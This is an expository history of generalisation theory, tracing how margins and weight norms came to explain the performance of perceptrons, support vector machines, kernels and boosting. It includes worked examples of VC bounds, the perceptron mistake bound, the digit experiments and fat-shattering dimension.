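# Weight norms and margins in generalisation theory, from support vector machines and boosting to neural networks

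## Margins, weight norms and the question the theory asked

Generalisation theory is the study of why a classifier fitted to a limited set of examples also works on new ones. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a label, such as "tree" or "not a tree". A training algorithm picks the function by adjusting a list of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the function's outputs match the labels people have given to a set of training examples.

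In the 1990s two methods predicted well with far more parameters than the accepted theory seemed to allow. Support vector machines separate two classes with a flat boundary in a space that may have a million dimensions. Boosting takes a weighted vote of many simple classifiers. Learning theorists concluded that they should measure the size of the weights, using a norm, instead of counting them. They compared this size with the margin, which is roughly how decisively the classifier gets its training examples right.

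### Training error and uniform convergence

A classifier's training error is the share of training examples it labels wrongly. Its error on new data is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source, and the difference between the two is the generalisation gap. Nobody can compute the error on new data directly, because it depends on an unknown probability distribution. Theorists therefore look for a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits this error by quantities they can measure from the training data and the classifier. They assume only that training examples and new examples come independently from the same distribution, which can be any distribution.

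If a classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training error is a fair estimate of its error on new data, because the training examples are a random sample, like the people in an opinion poll. But a training algorithm uses the data to choose a classifier with low training error, so that error can be misleadingly low. Suppose 1,000 classifiers all guess by coip flip. The chance that at least one of them gets ten out of ten examples right is about 62%. An algorithm that picks that classifier has a training error of zero but an error of 50% on new data.

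Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, worked out when a large sample rules this out. The property they wanted is uniform convergence: training error close to true error for every classifier in a set at once, so that it no longer matters which one the algorithm picks. For $n$ examples (at least $2/\varepsilon^2$ of them) they proved that

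$$P(\text{the largest gap in the set exceeds } \varepsilon) \le 4\,m(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8}.$$

Here $m(r)$ is the largest number of labellings that the set can give to $r$ points. The proof replaces the unobservable true error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of $n$ examples, which introduces a factor of two. Even an infinite set of classifiers produces at most $m(2n)$ labellings of the $2n$ points. For any one labelling, randomly shuffling the points between the two samples seldom puts most of the mistakes in one of them. Adding up these small probabilities over all the labellings gives the bound.

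The bound is useful only if $m(r)$ grows slowly enough. Classifiers that cut a line at one point and call everything to the left positive can label $r$ points in only $r+1$ ways, so the shrinking exponential soon makes the bound small. If a set of classifiers can produce all $2^r$ labellings at every sample size, the bound never becomes small. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that $m(r)$ either equals $2^r$ for every $r$ or grows no faster than a fixed power of $r$.

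### VC dimension, and where counting parameters gives out

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. It measures the set's capacity, or how rich the set is. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension three. They can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but they can never split four points in all sixteen. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Flat boundaries in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d+1$, which is also their number of parameters, counting the offset.

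Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, gives the resulting bound in its usual form. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h)+1) - \ln(\eta/4)}{n}},$$

where $h$ is the VC dimension. Take 10,000 examples and 95% confidence. The square root comes to about 0.25 when $h$ is 100 and to 0.63 when $h$ is 1,000. It passes 1 when $h$ reaches about 3,700, or 0.37 of the sample size, as Burges notes. From there on the bound is vacuous: it limits an error rate to something above 100%, which is true of every classifier ever built.

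VC dimension can differ from parameter count. Burges repeats a well-known example, a classifier that takes the sign of $\sin(\alpha x)$. It has one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a suitable $\alpha$ can give any labels to the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. In the models people used, though, the two increased together. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) studied neural networks with $W$ weights and $N$ units that each output plus or minus one. They proved that the VC dimension is at most $2W\log_2(eN)$, and that for large networks with one hidden layer it is also at least about $W$. Their rule of thumb, which leaves out constants and logarithms, is that the number of training examples needed is the number of weights divided by the acceptable error rate. For 90% accuracy, that means ten examples per weight.

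A bound of this kind gives no useful guarantee when there are more parameters than examples. A linear classifier with at least as many weights as training examples can typically fit any labelling of them, including labels from coin flips, for which the error on new data is 50%. Zero training error is therefore not evidence of low error on new data. Tighter arithmetic would not fully remove this difficulty, because Baum and Haussler also proved a converse for one-hidden-layer networks, which shows that any algorithm with too few examples per weight will fail on *some* distributions of data.

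The word "some" allows for exceptions. Burges's cautionary example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. It has infinite VC dimension and no training error, yet it can still predict well. Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than...* (1996), observed that neural networks also often performed well, with training sets considerably smaller than the number of weights. The theory therefore needed a different quantity that can be small even when the parameter count is huge and that takes account of the data at hand.

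### The margin and its scale

A linear classifier computes $f(x) = w\cdot x$, a weighted sum of the inputs, and predicts its sign. (An offset can be treated as one more weight, on an input that always equals 1.) The correct label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the raw margin on an example is $y\,f(x)$. The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and large when $f(x)$ is also far from zero, where the prediction would change.

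Requiring a classifier to separate points by a wide margin reduces the number of labellings it can produce. For example, a line can separate two points a millimetre apart, but not with a centimetre of clearance on each side. A margin could therefore help explain generalisation where a parameter count fails, because the available margin depends on the data as well as the model.

The raw margin is flawed because scaling up the weights can make it as large as we like without changing any prediction. Let $w = (3, 4)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, with correct label $+1$. The raw margin is $3\times2 + 4\times1 = 10$. Doubling the weights to $(6, 8)$ raises it to 20 and doubles every other raw margin too, but every prediction stays the same.

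The cure is to divide by the size of $w$. Lecture notes from Stanford show what the division means geometrically. Start at $x$ and walk a distance $\gamma$ straight towards the boundary, which is the direction $-w/\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the ordinary length of $w$. You arrive when $w\cdot x - \gamma\lVert w\rVert = 0$, so

$$\gamma = \frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

In the example, the length of $w$ is 5, so the distance is $10/5 = 2$. After doubling, the distance is $20/10$, which is still 2. A margin divided by a weight norm is called a normalised margin.

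The norm is just as meaningless without the margin. Sutherland (2023), in *Margins and SVMs*, points out that allowing only short weight vectors leaves the VC dimension unchanged. Any classifier can shrink its weights to meet the limit without changing its predictions, although its raw margins shrink too.

Margin theory and weight-size theory are therefore one theory, because only the ratio of the raw margin to $\lVert w\rVert$ matters. If the length of $w$ is fixed at 1, a good classifier has large margins. If the smallest raw margin on the training set is fixed at 1 instead, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example is $1/\lVert w\rVert$, so a good classifier has small weights. Support vector machines maximise this distance. The distance also depends on the units of the inputs, since measuring in millimetres instead of metres makes it a thousand times larger, so the theorems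 also include a measure of input size.

With more than two classes, the model computes one score per class, and the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. For a voting classifier, it is the total weight of the votes for the correct label minus the total for the strongest wrong label, with the voting weights scaled to sum to one. The scale problem is worse in a neural network because the scale factors of the layers multiply. In a network of $L$ layers with ReLU units (which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero) and no offsets, doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^L$. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw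 margins looked much alike, but dividing them by a quantity built from the norms of the layers showed that the random labels were the harder problem.

### Four norms

There is more than one way to measure the size of a set of weights, and this history turns on four.

The Euclidean norm, or l2 norm, of a weight vector is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For $(3, -4)$ it is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, here $3+4 = 7$. The two can differ far more when the weight is spread over many coordinates. Ten thousand weights of 0.01 each have a Euclidean norm of 1 and an l1 norm of 100.

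The other two norms apply to matrices, the rectangular tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean norm of the matrix's entries, taken as one long list. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, which equals its largest singular value. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4 stretches the first coordinate threefold and the second fourfold. It stretches no vector by more than a factor of four, so its spectral norm is 4, while its Frobenius norm is 5.

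| Weights | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean or Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single row (3, 4) | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 × 100 identity matrix | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The first row of the table matters for the history because the spectral, Frobenius and Euclidean norms of a single weight vector are the same number. The vector is a matrix with one row, and it stretches an input most when the input points along it, by a factor equal to the vector's own length. The three norms differ only when weights form matrices with several rows and columns, as in multi-class models and the layers of a network.

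The original two-class support vector machine has one weight vector, and its theory used that vector's Euclidean norm. Boosting has one list of voting weights, and its theory used their l1 norm. Neither theory relied on spectral norms, which became central only around 2017, in bounds for deep networks. The spectral norm of a single vector equals its Euclidean norm, so writing "spectral norm" into the support vector machine theorems would change only the terminology.

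Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, compared the two early choices of norm. Boosting and support vector machines both look for a linear combination with large margins in a space of very many dimensions, and in their view the right norm depends on the inputs. The l1 norm suits inputs whose coordinates all have a similar range, such as the plus-or-minus-one outputs of the classifiers in a vote. The Euclidean norm suits inputs with small Euclidean length. A vector of a million such outputs has length 1,000, even though each entry is only plus or minus one. The choice of norm also changes what a normalised margin measures. For $w = (3,4)$ and $x = (2,1)$, the Euclidean margin is 2, which is the distance from $x$ to the boundary. The l1 margin is $10/7$, about 1.43, which is the smallest limit on the change in each coordinate that still lets $x$ reach the boundary.

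### Penalty, constraint and bound

In generalisation theory, a norm can be a penalty, a constraint or a term in a bound, and people arguing about whether "norms explain generalisation" often switch between these roles.

With a penalty, the training algorithm minimises the training loss (a measure of how badly the model fits) plus $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, where the user sets $\lambda$. With a constraint, it minimises the loss among weight vectors with $\lVert w\rVert \le B$. Sutherland notes that for linear classifiers with the loss that support vector machines use, each $B$ has some $\lambda$ that leads to the same solution and vice versa, though no formula converts one into the other. For neural networks, the best penalised solution still solves the constrained problem with $B$ set to that solution's norm, but without convexity (a bowl-shaped loss) some constrained solutions do not correspond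 to any $\lambda$.

In a bound, the norm is something a person computes after training. A version that Sutherland proves for linear classifiers has roughly this shape:

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{margin loss on the training set} + \frac{4C\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{n}} + \text{smaller terms}.$$

The margin loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a raw margin of 1 or more, and it falls linearly from 1 to 0 in between. $C$ limits the typical length of the inputs. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so with $C = 1$, a weight norm of 10 and 10,000 examples, the middle term is 0.4 whether $w$ has ten entries or ten million. A term of that size does not make the bound vacuous, but it does leave it loose.

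The theorem holds for every $w$ at once, so nobody has to choose a cap in advance. The proof applies a fixed-cap bound to a series of caps, each double the last, and gives each a smaller share of the permitted probability of failure than the one before. Choosing the cap afterwards loosens the bound only slightly.

A bound can suggest a penalty to use in training, because minimising the right-hand side above amounts to minimising a loss plus a multiple of the norm. Bartlett drew the same connection for neural networks in 1996 to support weight decay, the practice of shrinking the weights a little at each training step. The bound is only a loose guide to the penalty, however. Sutherland doubts that $4C/\sqrt{n}$ is the right coefficient, since the bound may be far from tight, and support vector machines in practice penalise the squared norm and leave $\lambda$ for the user to tune. A bound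 can also be studied without a penalty in training. Bartlett and colleagues switched off weight decay and all other regularisation in their main experiments, then computed the norms of the trained weights.

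## 1962–1995: Maximum-margin classifiers and the Euclidean norm

### A limit on the perceptron's mistakes

One of the earliest theorems involving a margin concerned the perceptron, a linear classifier that Frank Rosenblatt and his group proposed in 1957. Its training algorithm can start with all weights at zero and goes through the examples one at a time. It leaves the weights unchanged if they classify an example correctly. Otherwise, it adds the input to the weights when the correct label is $+1$ and subtracts it when the label is $-1$.

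Rosenblatt's group proved that these corrections eventually stop if some linear classifier separates the examples. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a much shorter proof, which he had presented in a talk in April 1962. He stated only that the number of corrections is finite, but his two inequalities also give an upper bound on it.

Let $R$ be the length of the longest input, and suppose that some weight vector $u$ of length 1 has a margin of at least $\gamma$ on every example. Each correction adds $yx$ to $w$, which raises $w\cdot u$ by at least $\gamma$. After $k$ mistakes, $w\cdot u$ is therefore at least $k\gamma$. Because $u$ has length 1, $\lVert w\rVert \ge w\cdot u \ge k\gamma$.

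But $w$ cannot keep growing at this rate. A correction changes its squared length to

$$\lVert w + yx\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2 + 2y\,(w\cdot x) + \lVert x\rVert^2.$$

The middle term is never positive, because the algorithm makes a correction only when $w$ fails on $x$. The squared length therefore grows by at most $R^2$ per mistake, which gives $\lVert w\rVert^2 \le kR^2$. Putting the two inequalities together gives $k^2\gamma^2 \le kR^2$, or

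$$k \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes during training, no matter how many weights it has or how often it goes through the data. The theorem does not directly limit the error on new data.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis were working on that second problem at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. According to *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (Chervonenkis, 2015), they had estimated how many examples a linear classifier needs, but the estimate grew with the square of the number of dimensions and held only for discrete inputs, such as strings of zeros and ones. In autumn 1963 Aizerman, who led a rival laboratory at the institute, spoke about Novikoff's theorem. His group used it to show that about $D^2/\rho^2$ examples are enough for good performance on new data, where $D$ is the diameter of the set of inputs and $\rho$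 is the width of the gap between the classes.

The rival estimate did not involve the dimension but needed a wide gap, whereas Vapnik and Chervonenkis's own estimate allowed the gap to be arbitrarily narrow. Chervonenkis recalls that the dimension and $D^2/\rho^2$ soon turned out to be "in some respect interchangeable", and that nobody could get a good estimate without limiting one or the other.

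### The optimal hyperplane and Vapnik's bound

By the time of Aizerman's talk, Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already submitted *On a Class of Perceptrons* (1964), which describes a training method that relies on a margin. They wanted a guarantee of finding weights that separate the patterns whenever such weights exist, which they thought earlier perceptron methods lacked. They considered all weight vectors of length 1 that score every example of a pattern above the examples of other patterns. They chose the one with the highest minimum score on the pattern's own examples and called it the pattern's "generalized portrait".

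They proved that this vector is unique and that it is a weighted sum of a few "extreme vectors", later called support vectors, which are the examples that lie exactly at the threshold. A hyperplane is a flat boundary in a space of any dimension. The later version of the method, the optimal hyperplane, also adjusts the offset so that the boundary lies halfway between the closest examples of the two classes.

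The 1964 paper gave no bound on the error of such a classifier on new data. Vapnik later supplied one by way of the VC dimension. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, states it for inputs inside a sphere of radius $R$ and for hyperplanes with margin $\gamma$, which give no verdict on any input closer to the boundary than $\gamma$. In $d$ dimensions, the VC dimension $h$ of this set satisfies

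$$h \le \min\left(\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2},\, d\right) + 1.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ again, the ratio $R^2/\gamma^2$ is 100, so $h$ is at most 101, whether the space has a thousand dimensions or a billion. Without the margin condition, $h$ would be 1,001 in a thousand dimensions and 1,000,000,001 in a billion. Doubling the margin to 0.2 cuts the ratio to 25.

For boundaries that pass through the origin, Novikoff's theorem gives a quick proof. Suppose that hyperplanes with margin $\gamma$ can label $m$ points in every possible way. If we show the points to a perceptron one by one, and each time declare that the correct label is the opposite of its prediction, it makes $m$ mistakes. Some hyperplane with margin $\gamma$ produces exactly these labels, so by Novikoff's theorem the number of mistakes, $m$, is at most $(R/\gamma)^2$.

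Vapnik's (2020) lecture slides state the bound in terms of the weight norm. If inputs have length at most 1 and $\lVert w\rVert^2 \le B$, then $h \le \min(B, d) + 1$. This is the same bound if the raw margins are at least 1, because the distance from the boundary to the nearest example is then at least $1/\lVert w\rVert$. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to a weight norm of 10 and $B = 100$. The slide omits the condition on the raw margins, but the bound fails without it, for the reason Sutherland gives.

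Vapnik's theorem also requires $\gamma$ to be fixed before anyone sees the data, but a support vector machine's margin depends on the training set. Theorists closed this gap only later in the 1990s.

### Structural risk minimisation and weight decay

A bound with two terms, training error and capacity, suggests a way to choose between simple and complex classifiers, which Vapnik called structural risk minimisation. The user arranges the classifiers in nested sets of increasing capacity, such as polynomials of degree up to 1, up to 2, and so on. The user then finds the classifier with the lowest training error in each set, adds the set's capacity term to that error, and picks the classifier with the smallest total.

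Suppose that on 10,000 examples, a set of functions with VC dimension 100 reaches a training error of 10%, and one with VC dimension 1,000 reaches 2%. Adding Burges's capacity terms, 0.25 and 0.63, gives totals of about 0.35 and 0.65, so the method picks the smaller set, whereas minimising training error alone would pick the larger one. Vapnik's overview recommends the method for small samples, defined as fewer than 20 examples per unit of VC dimension.

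The theory offers little guidance on how to arrange the sets. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* (Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, 1991) compared three familiar ways to simplify a linear classifier and showed that all three work by the same mechanism. Before training, principal component analysis removes directions in which the inputs vary little. Pruning deletes weights after training. For weight decay, each nested set contains the classifiers with $\lVert w\rVert^2$ below a cap, and the cap rises from one set to the next.

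Their argument uses the shape of the training loss, which for a linear classifier trained on squared error is a bowl. The bowl is steep in some directions of weight space and almost flat in others. It is flat where the inputs have little spread, and there a weight can go to zero with hardly any increase in the loss. Principal component analysis and pruning remove such directions outright. Weight decay has a softer effect: if the curvature in direction $i$ is $c_i$ and the strength of the decay is $\lambda$ (suitably scaled), it multiplies the weight in that direction by $c_i/(c_i+\lambda)$. The authors therefore proposed an effective capacity of

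$$h' = \sum_i \frac{c_i}{c_i+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with curvature 99 counts as 0.99 of a dimension, and one with curvature 0.01 counts as about 0.01. Pruning gives a similar sum, but each direction counts as one or zero. Guyon and colleagues caution that the formula for weight decay holds only when the curvatures are widely spread.

They tested these ideas on 1,200 small images of handwritten digits, half for training and half for testing. The best amount of weight decay cut the test error of a linear classifier from 12.7% to 6.3%, and heavy blurring of the images brought it down to 4.3%. Blurring had no effect without weight decay. When they added products of pairs of pixels as inputs, the error was 3.3% with almost no decay, 1.5% with the best amount and 0.8% with some blurring as well. This last classifier had 66,049 weights and was trained on 600 examples, but its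 effective capacity at the best settings was 196.

The amount of decay that minimised the theoretical bound also minimised the test error. This is encouraging, although the bound had to be rescaled to fit on the same graph, so the location of its minimum was more informative than its value. Unlike VC dimension, which is a property of a set of classifiers alone, the effective capacity also depends on the training inputs.

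This explanation of weight decay still depends on dimension, since small weights help by suppressing directions in which the data vary little. Vapnik's margin bound is more general because it can be small even when the data vary equally in every direction.

### From the widest margin to the smallest norm

The optimal hyperplane became a practical method at Bell Labs, where Vapnik shared an office with Isabelle Guyon. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon (2016) recalls heated discussions with him while most colleagues worked on neural networks. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, decided to implement Vapnik's algorithm from the 1960s in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. This work led to *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992).

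The paper shows how the search for a wide margin becomes a search for small weights. Write the classifier's output as $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$. The classifier has margin $M$ if

$$\frac{y_k\,f(x_k)}{\lVert w\rVert} \ge M \quad\text{for every training example } k.$$

The aim is to make $M$ as large as possible. Because the scale of $w$ and $b$ is arbitrary, the user has to settle it somehow. One option is to fix $\lVert w\rVert = 1$ and maximise $M$. Boser and colleagues instead fixed the product, $M\lVert w\rVert = 1$. Then $M = 1/\lVert w\rVert$, and the largest $M$ goes with the smallest $\lVert w\rVert$. Multiplying the inequality by $\lVert w\rVert$ leaves the problem

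$$\text{minimise } \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_k\,f(x_k) \ge 1 \text{ for every } k.$$

In the earlier example, where $w = (3,4)$ and the raw margin is 10, dividing the weights by 10 reduces the raw margin to 1. The new vector, $(0.3, 0.4)$, has length 0.5, so the distance is still $1/0.5 = 2$.

This is a quadratic programming problem, for which good algorithms already existed. Unlike the training problem for a neural network, it has no local minima other than the global one. The norm is Euclidean because the margin is an ordinary distance.

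In one experiment, Boser and colleagues compared classifiers that differed only in the training criterion. On clean images of digits written by ten people, the maximum-margin hyperplane made fewer test errors than hyperplanes trained to minimise the mean squared error. However, they wrote that the largest possible margin does not guarantee the best generalisation.

### Kernels

Flat boundaries in the space of raw pixels are too simple for many tasks. A standard remedy is to compute new features, such as all products of two pixels, and separate the classes in the larger feature space. But a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 in 200 inputs can require a space with a billion dimensions, too many to handle directly.

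Boser and colleagues avoided this by using a property of the optimal hyperplane, that its weight vector is a combination of support vectors. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features computed from $x$, then $w = \sum_k \alpha_k y_k\,\phi(x_k)$, where $\alpha_k$ is zero for every example that is not a support vector. The output is therefore

$$f(x) = \sum_k \alpha_k y_k\,\phi(x_k)\cdot\phi(x) + b.$$

The features appear only in dot products, and for some choices of $\phi$ a simple function of the original inputs, called a kernel, gives the dot product directly. For polynomials of degree $q$, the kernel is $K(u,v) = (u\cdot v + 1)^q$.

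For $u = (1,2)$, $v = (3,1)$ and $q = 2$, the kernel is $(5+1)^2 = 36$. We get the same result with more work if we compute the features $(1, \sqrt2 x_1, \sqrt2 x_2, x_1^2, x_2^2, \sqrt2 x_1x_2)$ for both vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products, $1+6+4+9+4+12 = 36$. The kernel saves little work with two inputs but a great deal with 256. Some kernels correspond to feature spaces of infinite dimension.

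The kernel trick came from an algorithm that Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer published in 1964. According to Guyon, Vapnik had suggested using products of features, and she proposed the kernel instead. Vapnik resisted at first because the competing team at his old institute had invented it, but Boser tried it anyway.

Kernels also make the weight norm easy to compute, since $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is a sum of terms $\alpha_j\alpha_k y_j y_k K(x_j,x_k)$. Vapnik's bound can therefore apply even in a space too large to write out. But the inputs get longer in that space. Under the polynomial kernel of degree $q$, an input of length 1 has a squared length of $2^q$, which is 2 for degree 1 and 128 for degree 7. The margin $\gamma$ has to grow with $R$ to keep $R^2/\gamma^2$ small.

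### The soft margin

The original method requires a boundary that separates the training examples without error, and a single mislabelled image can make such a boundary impossible or force its margin to be tiny. Boser and colleagues used this sensitivity to clean their data. The examples with the largest $\alpha_k$ were often meaningless or ambiguous, and removing them lowered the test error. In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) changed the method to tolerate such examples.

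They gave each example a slack $\xi_k \ge 0$, which measures how far it falls short of a raw margin of 1. A slack between 0 and 1 means that the example is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and a slack above 1 means that it is on the wrong side. The algorithm then minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\,F\Big(\sum_k \xi_k\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_k\,f(x_k) \ge 1 - \xi_k.$$

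Here $F$ is an increasing convex function (the square, in their experiments), and the user chooses $C$, the coefficient of the slack term, which is unrelated to the input length $C$ in Sutherland's bound. A larger $C$ puts more emphasis on avoiding violations and less on keeping the weights small. If $F$ is the identity, dividing the objective by $C$ gives a loss plus a penalty of $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, with $\lambda = 1/(2C)$. Cortes and Vapnik would have preferred to minimise the number of training errors, but that problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

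They justified the method by structural risk minimisation. When the classes are separable, the constraints keep the training error at zero, and minimising $w\cdot w$ minimises the capacity term. They wrote, "This minimization prevents an over-fitting problem." They based this on the claim that classifiers with a limited weight norm can have a VC dimension below the number of inputs, which again holds only if the raw margins are at least 1. The soft margin lets a user accept some training errors in return for lower capacity, even when perfect separation is possible.

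### The digit experiments

Cortes and Vapnik tested the method on handwritten digits from US mail, with 7,300 training images and 2,000 test images of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained ten classifiers, one per digit, and assigned each image to the digit whose classifier gave the highest output. They then raised the degree of the polynomial from 1 to 7.

| Degree | Dimensions of feature space | Support vectors per classifier | Test error |
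|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 200 | 12.0% |
| 2 | about 33,000 | 127 | 4.7% |
| 3 | about $10^6$ | 148 | 4.4% |
| 4 | about $10^9$ | 165 | 4.3% |
| 5 | about $10^{12}$ | 175 | 4.3% |
| 6 | about $10^{14}$ | 185 | 4.2% |
| 7 | about $10^{16}$ | 190 | 4.3% |

The dimensions in the table are rough. Counting each distinct product of pixels once gives a figure closer to $10^{13}$ for degree 7, which is still more than a billion dimensions per training image. The error fell slightly after degree 2 and then stayed level, but it should have risen steeply if the number of parameters controlled generalisation. The differences between degrees 3 and 7 amount to a few test images.

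The linear classifier had the most support vectors because it could not separate the data, and examples that violate the margin also count as support vectors. It misclassified an average of 34 training images per digit, while the degree-2 classifier misclassified only four across all digits.

The results were also good for the time. The best two-layer neural network had an error rate of 6.6%, and LeNet1, a five-layer network designed for digits, had 5.1%. The human error rate was 2.5%.

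A second test used 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels. Because the benchmark study lasted only two weeks, Cortes and Vapnik entered a single classifier of degree 4, with more than $10^8$ free parameters and no preprocessing. Its error was 1.1%, the same as LeNet4's, a network refined through a series of experiments. LeNet1's error was 1.7%, a nearest-neighbour method's 2.4% and a linear classifier's 8.4%. The benchmark's organisers found the result remarkable because the support vector machine had no built-in knowledge of geometry and would have done as well with the pixels scrambled.

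### Counting support vectors instead

The papers that credited the small norm also contained another explanation for good generalisation, and it does not involve a norm. Train an optimal hyperplane on $n+1$ examples, then remove one at random and train again. If the removed example was not a support vector, the boundary stays where it was and the example is still on the correct side. A mistake is possible only if it was a support vector. With $k$ support vectors, the chance of picking one is $k/(n+1)$. The removed example is as good as new to the second classifier, so on average over training sets,

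$$\text{error on new data} \le \frac{\text{expected number of support vectors}}{\text{number of training examples}}.$$

Chervonenkis found this argument in June 1966. Because the number of support vectors generally does not exceed the dimension, he and Vapnik finally had an estimate that depended only on dimension and did not need discrete inputs. Vapnik thought the result too simple to publish and embarrassing to have overlooked. It first appeared in their 1974 book. The argument soon led Chervonenkis to realise that he could replace the single held-out example with a second sample the same size as the first, which is the central step in their proof of uniform convergence.

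Boser and colleagues showed that only linearly independent support vectors need to be counted, and noted that the bound is not directly related to the number of adjustable parameters. The argument also works for the soft margin if the count includes every example with a non-zero $\alpha_k$.

On the postal digits, Cortes and Vapnik used the observed number of support vectors in place of the expected number. The bound was at most 3% for each single-digit classifier, and the actual test error was at most 1.5%. The bound was looser on the larger set of 60,000 examples. The classifier for the digit 9 had 2,765 support vectors, which gives a bound of 4.6%, but its test error was 0.63%. For the digit 1, the bound was 1.6% and the test error was 0.14%. These bounds are still far from vacuous, whereas a VC bound based on $10^8$ parameters would be useless with that many examples.

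A classifier can have few support vectors but a large weight norm, or many support vectors but a small norm. Suppose all the examples lie along one line in a space of a million dimensions, with the two classes almost touching. The optimal hyperplane needs only two support vectors, however narrow the gap, but $R^2/\gamma^2$ may be in the millions. Now suppose the classes form two tight, well-separated clusters, and each example differs slightly from its neighbours in a direction of its own. The margin is wide and $R^2/\gamma^2$ is small, but every example can be a support vector, so the leave-one-out bound on the error rate can be 100%.

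The postal experiment cannot settle which explanation is better. Cortes and Vapnik reported the number of support vectors at each degree but neither the margin nor $\lVert w\rVert$, so their results support the leave-one-out bound directly and the norm explanation only by inference. Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1995) provide evidence relevant to both explanations in *Extracting support data for a given task*. They found that different types of classifier relied on strongly overlapping sets of support vectors, each about 4% of the data. They also found that they could use the theory to predict which classifier would generalise best, given only its training-set performance and the characteristics of the learning machines.

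## 1994–1998: Proof that small weights can matter more than few weights

### A margin that depends on the data

Vapnik's bound of about $R^2/\gamma^2$ on the VC dimension could not fully explain why support vector machines work, because it applies only if the user picks the margin $\gamma$ before seeing the data. Structural risk minimisation has the same limitation, because the user must fix the nested sets of classifiers in advance. The set of all hyperplanes with a margin of 0.1 on the training set can't be fixed in advance, because it depends on the sample. A hyperplane that is at least 0.1 away from every point in one sample may pass through points in another.

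A limit on the weights, such as $\lVert w\rVert \le 10$, does give a fixed set, because it doesn't depend on the data. But Sutherland notes that it leaves the VC dimension unchanged, because VC dimension depends only on the sign of the output. The leave-one-out argument avoids this difficulty but bounds the error only on average over training sets. In *Robust Bounds on Generalization from the Margin Distribution*, Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1998) note that a bound on the expected error cannot guarantee reliable learning. Reliable learning requires a bound that holds with high probability for the one training set the user has.

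Theorists therefore needed a measure of capacity that reflects the size of the outputs as well as their signs. They could then use the norm to fix the set of functions in advance and measure the margin afterwards.

### Shattering with a gap

Such a measure came from research on learning probabilities. Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, studied functions that give the probability that an input has a certain label, such as the probability of rain given today's measurements. The learner observes whether it rained, but never the probability itself. In another of their examples, the function gives the share of people who would call someone of a given height "tall". This share presumably never falls as height increases, but we may not want to assume anything more about it.

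The usual way to extend VC dimension to such functions is to give each point $x_i$ a threshold $r_i$ and ask whether the functions can go above and below the thresholds in every possible pattern. Non-decreasing functions can do this for any number of points, so their dimension is infinite. Yet Kearns and Schapire had an efficient algorithm that learns them. The functions can produce all these patterns only by crossing the thresholds by tiny amounts, which do not matter when estimating a probability to within a few percentage points.

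They therefore required a gap. A set of functions shatters the points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with gap $\gamma$ if there are thresholds $r_1,\dots,r_m$ such that, for every choice of signs $b_i = \pm1$, some function $f$ in the set satisfies

$$b_i\,(f(x_i) - r_i) \ge \gamma \quad\text{for every } i.$$

The fat-shattering dimension, $\text{fat}(\gamma)$, is the largest number of points that the set can shatter with gap $\gamma$. A smaller gap is easier to achieve, so $\text{fat}(\gamma)$ never decreases as $\gamma$ shrinks.

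Non-decreasing functions with values between 0 and 1 can shatter at most $1/(2\gamma)$ points with margin $\gamma$. Shattering requires some function to be at least $\gamma$ above the threshold at one point and at least $\gamma$ below the threshold at the next point. Since the function never falls, the second threshold must be at least $2\gamma$ higher than the first, and only $1/(2\gamma)$ steps of that size fit between 0 and 1. The functions can shatter five points when $\gamma = 0.1$ and fifty when $\gamma = 0.01$.

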